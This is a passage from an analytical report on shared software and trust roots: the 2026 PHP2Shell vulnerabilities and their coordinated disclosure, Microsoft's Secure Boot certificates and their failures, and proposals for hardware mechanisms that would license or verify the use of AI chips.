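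A split is more dangerous for Bitcoin because Bitcoin has no vote that makes a block final. Both sides can keep adding blocks, and a merchant may hand over goods for a payment that exists on only one side. Someone may also be able to copy a payment from one chain and repeat it on the other. *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* (Faridi, 2026) describes this risk in connection with a disputed change to Bitcoin's rules.

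If all nodes have the same bug, they at least agree. In January 2024, Nethermind nodes dropped out only because other clients accepted a block that they rejected. If every node had run the same version of Nethermind, all of them would have rejected the block and probably carried on with another.

But using one client doesn't rule out splits, because operators upgrade at different times. In March 2013 one version of Bitcoin's client accepted a large block that another version rejected, and the chain split for several hours. Nodes that run the same client can also all accept the same error. In 2018 Bitcoin Core's developers fixed a flaw that would have let a miner create coins out of nothing, and every node running the affected versions would have accepted them. On Ethereum, a client with the same flaw could have made such coins final only if validators with two thirds of the stake were running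 it.

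## The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a free programming language. On 21 October 2026 its developers released an emergency update for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server. This was the kind of exposure Geer and colleagues had warned about in 2003. But the mass break-ins many people expected did not follow, partly because defenders could protect many sites together, since they shared the same code.

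Scribner's *Black October* (2026) gives 70% as PHP's share of websites whose server-side language is known. This is a share of sites, not computers, and one server may hold thousands of small sites. WordPress, a publishing program written in PHP, runs more than 40% of websites, according to ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued* (2026).

Both flaws were in PHP's engine, the program that runs code written in the language. If a request failed at the wrong moment, for example because it ran out of memory, the engine could leave damaged data behind and use it again later. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari et al., 2026) explains that attackers could exploit this to read passwords and keys from a server's memory or run their own programs on it. Careful programming of the website did not prevent this. Tzadik and colleagues, who work for the security company Wiz, built working exploits against WordPress,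 Drupal and Joomla, three separate publishing systems. Every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of the flaws, so running a different version did not help either.

### How an old bug became an exploit

Calif's *php2shell*, an account by one of the security firms that reported the flaws, traces the memory problem to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a remotely exploitable flaw in how PHP enforced its memory limit. In 2020 somebody reported a related bug that seemed harmless. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP with public money from the Sovereign Tech Agency. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that a limited budget narrowed the audit's scope. A PHP developer saw the first signs of what became PHP2Shell while fixing one of the faults Quarkslab had reported.

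According to Calif, the bug remained unfixed because nobody had proved that it was exploitable. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives another reason. PHP's security team had designed several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers new ways to crash servers, or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

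PHP's popularity added to the difficulty, because changing an engine is riskier when more programs depend on it. Geer had described Microsoft as facing the same choice between security and compatibility with older programs.

AI made the danger clear in 2026. The foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier that year. Calif, which the Patch the Planet programme had invited to audit PHP, did not expect to find anything critical in code that every lab had examined with AI. But Esser now worked with Calif, and his old findings suggested what to look for. Within days of starting, Calif's researchers had found the first parts of an attack on WordPress. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's publication *Patch the Planet*.

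Besides finding the bug, Tzadik and colleagues had to combine several flaws and test repeatedly to fit the attack to each target's memory layout. They describe this work as close to the limit of what human researchers could do, but with AI they adapted exploits to several applications within hours. Artificial diversity is meant to make such adaptation take too much effort.

### Two months of secrecy

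In coordinated disclosure, the people who find a flaw report it privately, and everyone who knows about it keeps quiet until a fix is ready. For PHP2Shell, this process took more than two months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying problem |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to exploit it |
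| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The flaws' identifiers leak, and PHP warns its users to prepare |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |

While PHP's developers worked on the fix, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare prepared protections for customers who could not install it immediately. A vulnerability in popular software is harder to keep secret because more organisations need to know about it. If fifty organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

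The vulnerabilities stayed secret until two days before the planned release. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the identifiers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with a false severity score but no technical details. The PHP Foundation moved the release from 22 to 21 October. It did not publish the fixes immediately because the distributors who package PHP for users were not ready, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Around 20:00 UTC, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted the video, but copies were already spreading.

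PHP's advance warning helped both attackers and operators. Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify said attackers were listing servers that ran PHP so that they could compare the old and new code as soon as the fix appeared (Greig, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026). Meanwhile, operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

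Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, could act without waiting for site owners. It turned on filtering rules by default at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, before PHP published the fixes. Cloudflare (2026) explains that the rules examine both requests and responses, so they can block an incoming attack or stop stolen data from leaving.

### The damage

The most visible disruption came from governments and companies, including Nintendo, taking services offline as a precaution until they could install the fixes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider doing this if they could not repair a system immediately. Estimates of how many sites closed range from dozens to hundreds. Because they shared the flaw, many services were unavailable at the same time, even where no attacker had broken in.

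There were many attacks, and CNA's *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* (2026) gives Cloudflare's count, but it doesn't show how many succeeded. On the day of the release, the security company watchTowr said that it had seen attackers try various AI-written tools and that none had succeeded. PHP's security team had not seen a working exploit in public use either, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026).

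Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, argued that the danger had been exaggerated. About ten hours after the announcement, thousands of supposed exploits were available online, but he said none worked against an ordinary installation of PHP. Several worked only because an AI model had added another serious flaw to the test server. Wiz's attacks did succeed, but its researchers were experts who had spent weeks on the problem. Taylor's account suggests that not everyone could yet get such an attack by asking a chatbot.

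At the end of October, the security journalist Zack Whittaker concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking, although much of the internet was still vulnerable. He also thought they were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The attempt Amazon recorded four days before the release suggested to him that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

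OffSeq, a website that tracks threats, reports confirmed compromises of devices made by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, but gives no total number of victims. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Wiz expected attackers to install web shells, hidden control panels that let them return later. A site's owner may not notice a web shell for months, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

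Most of the news in November was about further flaws. One had become public two days after the October release, but the PHP Foundation said it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left it for a routine update (Constantin (2026), *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP was preparing that update on 19 November. Later that day PHP released patches for seven critical flaws, one of which remained because the October repair had been incomplete (Arghire (2026), *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Tzadik and colleagues had expected the October repair to remove every variant of the problem. A single patch can protect most of the web, but a mistake in it leaves everyone who installed it exposed.

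### Sites that no longer receive fixes

PHP's developers fixed only version 8.2 and newer. Jardim estimated that roughly half of all PHP sites ran older versions. If so, about 35% of websites had no fix from the PHP project, a larger share than the websites that do not use PHP at all.

Some owners of sites running unsupported PHP versions may have had another source of patches. OffSeq lists patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, although PHP's notice said that 8.1 and older no longer receive updates. Both can be right if other suppliers provided the patches, as some Linux distributors do for old software. Owners could also upgrade to a supported version, but an old site may depend on features that newer versions have dropped.

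Filtering can protect an old version of PHP as well as a new one if the site's traffic passes through a company that filters it. Systems that nobody maintains are harder to protect. Jardim's examples were an old marketing site, a hosting control panel and a device with PHP built in. The release may have put these systems at greater risk by helping attackers find the flaws.

If the owners of neglected sites had used four unrelated engines, an attacker with one exploit could have reached only about a quarter of the sites. The sites would still have been vulnerable, because each engine would have had old flaws of its own.

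### Was it luck or shared code?

The 2003 report was right about the exposure, since PHP2Shell put most websites at risk at once. But it gave less weight to the advantages a common platform offers defenders. One team could prepare the fix for PHP, and a few network companies could shield many sites with filters before their owners acted. A comparable flaw in each of four engines would have required four fixes and four sets of filters.

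It is hard to tell how much these measures achieved, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Taylor compared them with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java component, and Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software. Attackers needed little skill to exploit either and began almost immediately. If PHP2Shell had been as easy to exploit, the leak on 20 October could have been disastrous, because the fixes were still a day away. Good coordination probably prevented many break-ins, but the case does not show that coordination would be enough against an easier flaw.

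The filtering that protects these sites is also a shared component, so a mistake in one company's rules could take down many sites at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did with Windows machines.

### AI and the choice between shared and diverse code

AI makes it cheaper for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which an AI system confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Each flaw would let somebody who could already run programs on a machine gain greater control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, and everyone who uses Linux can benefit from it. If the same machines ran four separately written kernels of similar size, defenders would need about $4.8 million to search them all as thoroughly.

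Attackers would face the same prices. A $1.2 million search of one shared kernel could give an attacker a way to attack every machine, but if the machines were split evenly among four kernels, the same search of one kernel could expose only a quarter of them. Searching all four would cost four times as much. Diversity therefore makes it more expensive to attack every machine, but it raises defenders' costs by the same factor. An attacker who needs only one machine can search the kernel that defenders have examined least.

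The outcome then depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the fix reaches users. PHP2Shell gives some reason to think flaws in popular code will not stay secret for long, since Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same underlying problem within two weeks. If AI systems repeatedly search widely used code, flaws that an attacker has saved up will lose their value sooner.

But frequent rediscovery also makes long secrecy dangerous. PHP's developers took 71 days to get from the first August reports to the release. OpenAI believed that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, yet somebody was trying to exploit them by 17 October. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI discovers, in which maintainers decide who learns of them first. The plan would help defenders more if it also shortened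 the time between report and release.

Cheap AI searches make even little-used software worth attacking, and a small project may have nobody available to fix what they find. Drawing on his experience maintaining packages for Gentoo Linux, Górny (2026) writes in *The next circle of security hell* that most projects are not prepared to handle security reports. He expects overwhelmed developers to stop relying on one another and include their own copies of shared components. The copies would contain the same flaws, as in a monoculture, but each would need its own patch, as with diverse software.

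A person still works on every PHP patch, although AI helps to sort the vulnerability reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, helped the PHP Foundation to create a second security team in May 2026 (The PHP Foundation (2026)). The foundation says that without its funding several people could not have worked on PHP2Shell full time.

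Quintin (2026) argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that companies should contribute money and people to open source projects. This is more practical than paying for several competing PHP engines. If the businesses behind 70% of websites have not properly funded one engine, they are unlikely to fund four. AI discovery of vulnerabilities strengthens the case for shared code among sites that install updates promptly, as long as the code's maintainers can keep up, and the case for diversity among systems that nobody will update. By Jardim's estimate, those systems could include up to half of all PHP sites.

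## Secure Boot: one set of keys for most personal computers

Since 2012, manufacturers have built the same few Microsoft certificates into nearly all personal computers except Apple's. A feature called Secure Boot uses these certificates to check which programs may run before the operating system starts. Secure Boot is the closest existing example of a root of trust shared by most devices, which makes it a useful precedent for hardware that would enforce rules on AI computation.

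### How a computer decides what may start

A signing key has two halves. Its owner keeps the private half secret and uses it to sign programs. Anyone can check those signatures with the public half, which comes in a file called a certificate. A computer's firmware, the built-in software that runs first, stores the certificates it needs to check other programs.

Microsoft (2025) describes two levels of keys and two lists:

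| Part | Who usually controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The computer's manufacturer | Authorises changes to the key exchange keys |
| Key exchange keys | Microsoft, sometimes also the manufacturer | Authorise changes to the two lists |
| Allowed list | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Holds the certificates of trusted signers |
| Revoked list | Microsoft | Blocks particular programs and signers |

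When someone switches the computer on, the firmware first checks option ROMs, the small programs built into graphics cards and other add-ons. It then checks the bootloader, and on a Windows machine the bootloader checks Windows. A program may run if a signer on the allowed list has signed it, unless the program or its signer is on the revoked list. According to Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux for businesses, a program with two signatures will not start if either signer has been revoked.

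Each computer has only one platform key, normally its manufacturer's own, so a Dell and an HP seem to have different roots of trust. But the allowed list decides what runs, and Microsoft says that all Windows devices have carried the same Microsoft certificates since Windows first supported Secure Boot. If a thief stole one of Microsoft's signing keys, both brands would accept the thief's programs. A company that buys from both to spread this risk is like the farmer who planted three corn hybrids with the same cytoplasm. (Macs and Chromebooks do add some diversity, because Apple and Google run their own start-up checks.)

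### Why Linux needs Microsoft's signature

Microsoft introduced Secure Boot with Windows 8 in 2012 and required manufacturers to turn it on to get Windows certification for their computers. A machine that trusted only Microsoft and its manufacturer would not have started Linux.

Matthew Garrett, who was working on the problem for the Linux distribution Fedora, set out the options in a blog post in May 2012. Fedora could have asked manufacturers to include a Fedora key. Several were willing, but there was no realistic chance that all of them would agree, so buyers would have had to check which computers could run Fedora. Smaller distributions would have had even less success. A single key for all of Linux would have avoided these problems, but somebody would have had to guard it and vet everyone who wanted a signature. Garrett expected this to cost millions of dollars, and nobody volunteered.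 Microsoft already offered to sign other people's programs, and access to the service cost $99.

Fedora and most other Linux distributions chose to have Microsoft sign a small bootloader called shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. Volunteers review each distribution's shim in public before Microsoft signs it. The firmware accepts shim because of Microsoft's signature, and shim checks the rest of the system against the distribution's certificate. A distribution can therefore update its kernel without a new signature from Microsoft.

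This arrangement avoids a great deal of negotiation. If 20 manufacturers and 50 distributions had to agree on keys in pairs, they would need 1,000 agreements, but with one signer in the middle they need 70. According to Red Hat, the arrangement also lets people install any operating system on any device, or two on the same one, and holds all of Linux to a common security standard. A small distribution does not have to run a key service that manufacturers would trust. One organisation can also revoke a dangerous program on every brand of computer.

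The specification allows many roots of trust, but interoperability led to one. Manufacturers wanted their machines to run everything, and the developers of each distribution wanted it to run on every machine, so both chose the key that everyone else already accepted.

### A test key in finished products

In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported a problem it called PKfail. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many manufacturers, had included a test platform key and expected them to replace it before selling their products. The key's label contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro were among the companies that left test keys in some of their products. Binarly listed almost 900 affected devices, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024, and found an untrusted platform key in more than 10% of the firmware files in its collection.

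The private half of one test key had leaked onto the internet. Anyone who had it could authorise new key exchange keys on an affected computer and use those to change the allowed list. The computer would then accept malicious software as trusted.

PKfail happened because manufacturers shared a platform key, at the one level of the chain where their keys were supposed to differ. The leak did no harm to machines whose manufacturers had made their own platform keys, as the designers intended, so a fleet with different platform keys would have contained it. Requiring a second key for the same changes would also have helped, provided that it was not another supplier's test key, but accepting either key would not, because an attacker would still have needed only the leaked one.

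### One flawed program on every allowed list

On 29 July 2020 another security company, Eclypsium, disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader that shim starts and most Linux distributions use. The flaw could let an attacker who already controlled a computer take over its start-up process and keep control even if the owner reinstalled the operating system. Computers that had only ever run Windows were exposed too, because their firmware trusted shim's signature and so would have let the flawed GRUB run.

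Old versions of GRUB still had valid signatures after the repair, so they had to go on the revoked list. People had to install the new versions first, or their computers would not start. Linux distributors, Microsoft and computer manufacturers had to coordinate the change. Red Hat's first repair left some machines unable to start even without the revocation.

The revocation list also had little room. According to shim's documentation, the response to BootHole added three certificates and 150 program fingerprints to it. These took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that computers typically reserve for the list, so three such incidents would nearly have filled it. Shim's developers then gave boot programs security version numbers, so that one short entry can block every version below a given number.

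The flaw was in a shared program, GRUB, but a shared key spread the risk to people who did not use GRUB. Adding a second trusted signer to every computer would have increased the risk, because a flawed program would have needed only one of the two signatures. Separate trusted keys for Windows and Linux machines would have protected the Windows machines, but their owners could not have installed Linux without changing the keys. Requiring two signers to approve each program would have helped only if a second reviewer had noticed a mistake that GRUB's developers had missed.

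A single channel for revocation does not ensure that anyone uses it. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (July 2026) reported that computers had still been accepting 11 old versions of shim that could defeat Secure Boot. Harper's *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* (2026) reports that outdated versions had been able to do this for over a decade. The oversight affected every computer that trusted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software.

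Revoking bootloaders that are still in use can lock people out of their systems. In August 2024 a Windows update blocked older versions of shim. Microsoft had meant to exempt computers that also ran Linux, but it failed to recognise some of them, and those computers could no longer start Linux with Secure Boot on. Microsoft is also cautious about revoking old versions of its own bootloader. Its guide *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* warns that the update fails on some firmware and tells organisations to try it on one device of each type first.

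### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft created its original certificates in 2011 with a life of 15 years.

| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | What Microsoft signed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange key | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists |
| Certificate for other companies' software | 27 June | Shim, other bootloaders and option ROMs |
| Windows certificate | 19 October | The Windows bootloader |

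Computers did not stop working on these dates. Firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry date, because an attacker who controls a computer can set its clock back. Enforcing the date would also have disabled graphics and network cards whose option ROMs had only the old signature. In *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*, Edge (2025) expected that old Linux installation discs would no longer boot, but Red Hat later explained that they still boot on any computer that keeps the old certificate.

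Microsoft can no longer sign anything new with the old keys. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a computer without the replacements still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates. But it can no longer receive new revocations or repairs to the Windows bootloader, so its protection against start-up attacks gradually becomes outdated. Such a computer may still accept the 11 old versions of shim, because Microsoft revoked them three weeks after the key exchange key expired.

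Steve McIntyre thinks Microsoft began the replacement very late (*Secure Boot and CA Rollover*, 2026). He works on Secure Boot for the Linux distribution Debian and helps review shims. A common rule of thumb is to start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which here would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and started signing other companies' software with them in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired.

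Windows Update delivered the new certificates to most computers automatically, in stages. Microsoft's February 2026 updates extended delivery to more of the devices it called "High Confidence". Microsoft also replaced the certificate for other companies' software with two, one for bootloaders and one for option ROMs, so a computer can now trust its graphics card's option ROM without also trusting every Linux bootloader.

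### Which computers missed the update

Microsoft could not replace its key exchange key alone. The manufacturer's platform key has to authorise the change, so every manufacturer had to sign Microsoft's new key for its own machines. Edge reports that at least one had lost the private half of its platform key. Nobody had ever tried to replace that key in computers already sold.

Other machines were too old to receive new firmware. Dell promises it only for models whose service life ended after 2025, according to its *Secure Boot Transition FAQ*. HP provides none for models from 2017 or earlier. Windows Update may still install the certificates on an old Dell, but Dell warns owners in *Expiration des certificats Secure Boot Microsoft 2011 pour les plates-formes hors périmètre* not to reset the keys afterwards. The firmware keeps a second copy of the factory keys, and a reset would restore the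 old ones. Red Hat found that certain HP and Fujitsu machines could not receive changes to the allowed list.

Nobody has published a count of the computers that did not get the new keys, but figures from 2025 give an idea of the scale. Richard Hughes, who runs a service that delivers firmware updates to Linux machines, told Fedora's developers that about 98% of updates to the key exchange key and about 99% of updates to the allowed list succeeded. If the two fail independently, both succeed on about 97% of computers, and about 30,000 in every million miss at least one. Resetting the firmware fixed some of these failures by freeing enough space for the new keys.

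By the end of June 2026, Microsoft had labelled updates for the remaining computers either "paused", where a known fault still needed a repair, or "blocked", where the hardware or firmware could not accept the new certificates automatically (Microsoft, 2026). Two weeks later, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported that older devices without manufacturer support might never get the certificates.

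### What the update broke

The worst reported failures were on HP's business computers. According to Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026), firmware that HP released in early April made some of them prompt for a disk recovery key at every startup.

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, stores its key in a security chip. The chip releases the key only if measurements of the start-up process match those recorded earlier. Changing the Secure Boot keys changes the measurements, so Windows has to record new ones. On the HP machines the change never finished, and the measurements did not match at the next start either. HP confirmed the fault and said it could also prevent the new certificates from installing. Some owners reported that their computers froze before reaching Windows.

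The update also failed on some virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one, even though Microsoft controlled both the keys and the simulated hardware. Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) lists failures on the company's Hyper-V system, which it repaired in March and April, and on some machines in its Azure cloud, which it still had not repaired in July.

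If a computer will not start after receiving the new certificates, Microsoft (2025) suggests turning Secure Boot off. This lets the owner use the computer again but removes the protection the certificates were meant to preserve.

On the day the Windows certificate expired, Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) predicted that most computers would still start normally. Compatibility is the more lasting problem. McIntyre reports that some new computers trust only the 2023 certificates and will not boot older versions of Linux, while an old computer without the update will not boot a shim that has only the new signature.

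The shared element here was an administrator, Microsoft. It chose the expiry dates and the timetable, and nearly every manufacturer and Linux distribution had to follow them. A second root run by another organization, with certificates that expired in different years, would have given people another way to start new software on computers that had missed Microsoft's update.

Red Hat's shim similarly carries both the 2011 and 2023 Microsoft signatures, so it starts on a computer that trusts either key. Dell has been shipping new models with both certificates since late 2024. Including both protects against problems during the switch from the old key to the new one, but not against a bad decision by Microsoft, which controls both keys.

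A second root would not have prevented HP's failures, because the fault was in the firmware that has to store any new key, whoever issues it. Manufacturers would also have had two sets of certificates to renew, and so twice as many chances to make a mistake.

The certificate is also very hard to revoke because so much software depends on it. Red Hat advises customers not to revoke Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' software, even after installing the new one, because the dual-signed shim would no longer start and some hardware would stop working properly. If someone stole the private key, Microsoft would have to choose between leaving most of the world's PCs open to software signed with it and breaking many of them.

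### Objections to depending on Microsoft

In 2011, before Secure Boot reached the market, the Free Software Foundation warned that manufacturers could use it to stop people from installing the operating systems they wanted. The foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, proposed calling the feature "Restricted Boot" wherever owners could not turn it off or add their own keys. Geer and colleagues had expressed a similar fear about trusted computing in 2003.

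Microsoft's rules for Windows 8 gave the foundation some reason to worry. They required manufacturers to let owners turn Secure Boot off on ordinary PCs, but prohibited this on Windows devices with ARM processors, the kind used in phones. In 2015, with Windows 10, Microsoft stopped requiring that option on ordinary PCs. Hispalinux, a Spanish association of Linux users, had complained to the European Commission in 2013 that Secure Boot obstructed competition, but the commission did not act against Microsoft.

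In June 2012 a reader of Garrett's blog, mjg59, asked whether Secure Boot would mean the end of coreboot, a free replacement for manufacturers' firmware. Microsoft's signature on shim does not resolve this concern, because it lets people replace the operating system but not the firmware that checks it.

Owners who reject Microsoft's role can install their own keys on many computers. One commenter on Edge's article had done so but thought it uncommon, and others agreed. Installing keys takes some skill, and it does not help newcomers, who have to boot an installation disc before they have their own keys. Removing Microsoft's certificates can also disable add-on hardware that depends on them.

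The lock-out that the foundation feared has mostly not happened on ordinary PCs, because Microsoft has kept signing shim for more than a decade. McIntyre says Microsoft promised to keep using the old key until the last day to make the 2026 change easier. But Linux still depends on Microsoft's signature. McIntyre calls Microsoft's position as gatekeeper "very unpopular in some quarters", and Edge points out that Linux developers support old computers that Microsoft and the manufacturers have lost interest in.

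Manufacturers can also withdraw the permission without refusing anyone. HP told customers whose computers were stuck in the recovery loop to enable trust in other companies' bootloaders so that the new certificates would install. It then advised those who did not need such bootloaders to turn the trust off again. This is sensible for a company that runs only Windows, because with the trust off its computers would have rejected the GRUB versions affected by BootHole. But anyone who later wants to install Linux on one of those computers will have to find the setting and turn it back on.

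## Proposals to govern computation through hardware

Training one of the most capable AI models takes months on thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators. Few companies make these chips, so some researchers see them as a good place to enforce rules about dangerous AI. Unlike Secure Boot, the hardware they propose would report or restrict what people do with a computer after it has started.

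The mildest proposals would have a chip prove roughly where it is. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), this would help owners show that nobody had diverted their chips to a buyer barred by export controls. Others would have a chip prove what it has run, which could show, for example, that nobody had used it to train a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. The strictest would make a chip stop working without a current licence.

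If a chip only reports how it is used, a flaw in its root of trust can let a forbidden use pass as legitimate, but the owner can keep working. If the chip needs a licence to run, a flaw can also lock the owner out.

### Chips that need a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a licensing design in which every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a security module. The module would block the chip from operating unless its software was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could refuse to renew it for a smuggled chip.

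Users would have to install security fixes. That would prevent cases like the old PHP sites that nobody updates, but a faulty update could reach every chip, as CrowdStrike's reached its customers' machines.

Anyone relying on this design has to trust both the chip company, which builds the module, and the licence issuer. Each licence would unlock only one chip, but someone who stole the issuer's signing key could write licences for all of them.

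CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, but that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security. It recommends government programmes to attack the mechanisms and a public prize for finding flaws.

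*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of security blocks in each chip, each checking for authorisation. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to disable the rest. This is redundancy rather than diversity, because if all the blocks accept the same signing key, a stolen key would pass the check in every block.

### A separate processor to watch the chip

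*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the rest of the world and can read everything that goes in or out. Both chips are inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If anyone tries to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys and may destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The tamper detector is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

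The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. A rival country could check the statement without learning how the model worked. The processors could also enforce rules, and anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states might have the power to change those rules. A processor that received no update for, say, three months would block its chip.

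The design would be open source, so that anyone could inspect it. Inspectors would also have to check that factories had followed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest international oversight of production and detailed tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them about 63% of the time. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls below 10%, and Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one altered device. Sampling also does little to catch a mistake in the design itself, because every sampled device would contain the mistake but inspectors would still have to recognise it.

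Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that it would take one to four years to add new hardware to the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Changing the firmware of existing chips would be faster, but it would depend on the manufacturer's signature and the chips' existing security. On some devices, an attacker can bypass the signature check by disturbing the voltage at exactly the right moment.

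### Several keys, and sometimes several processors

Aarne and Petrie give the fullest account of how to avoid depending on one party. In their basic arrangement, changing the rules requires signatures from every member of a small group of major states or blocs. If the members cannot agree, a majority could extend the existing rules so that the chips do not lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for operating licences.

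Under these arrangements, no state could impose a new rule or switch off a rival's chips on its own, but one state could license chips that all the others would have refused. Aarne and Petrie chose to guard against lock-out here, even though doing so creates more opportunities for false approval.

Giving each state its own key would not create independent roots of trust, because the same processor would check all their signatures. A flaw in that check could let an attacker bypass every state at once.

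Aarne and Petrie also sketch a device with two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other, so countries outside the two blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

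They expect the extra processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They don't explain how the two processors would work together, which is a serious gap because a harmless difference between the processors could lock the device. The processors would also follow the same specification, so they might share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

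Another option, closer to a mixed fleet, is for each of the two blocs to build the enclosures for the other's chips. This gives each bloc a reason to make enclosures that the other cannot open. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, since one bloc could hide a flaw in it that restricted the other's chips.

Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried that one state could secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. If every rule change needs that state's signature, it can block any change, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer follows. They think this possibility alone might make automatic enforcement unacceptable to major states.

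Their simple model of an AI race between two states shows why. A state that keeps the agreement gets a value of 1. A state that breaks it gets W if it wins the race and nothing if it loses or if the race ends in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement pays if

W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state would need more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead, a 56% chance is enough. A secret flaw that frees only one side's chips could easily give that side such an advantage. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable than enforced rules, because the other side could respond as soon as it discovered a violation.

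### Checking from outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification rather than relying on the chip alone. One uses security features in the AI chips. Two use separate devices to record data passing between chips or to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

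Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current AI chips are secure enough. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and confidential computing, which is hardware meant to keep programs and data secret even from a computer's operator. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing a separate monitoring device should be much cheaper, and its designers can put security ahead of speed.

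The proposals ask people to trust different parties:

| Design | Who builds the trusted part | Whose approval the chip needs | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security module with licences | The chip company | The manufacturer or a regulator | Official testers and prize seekers |
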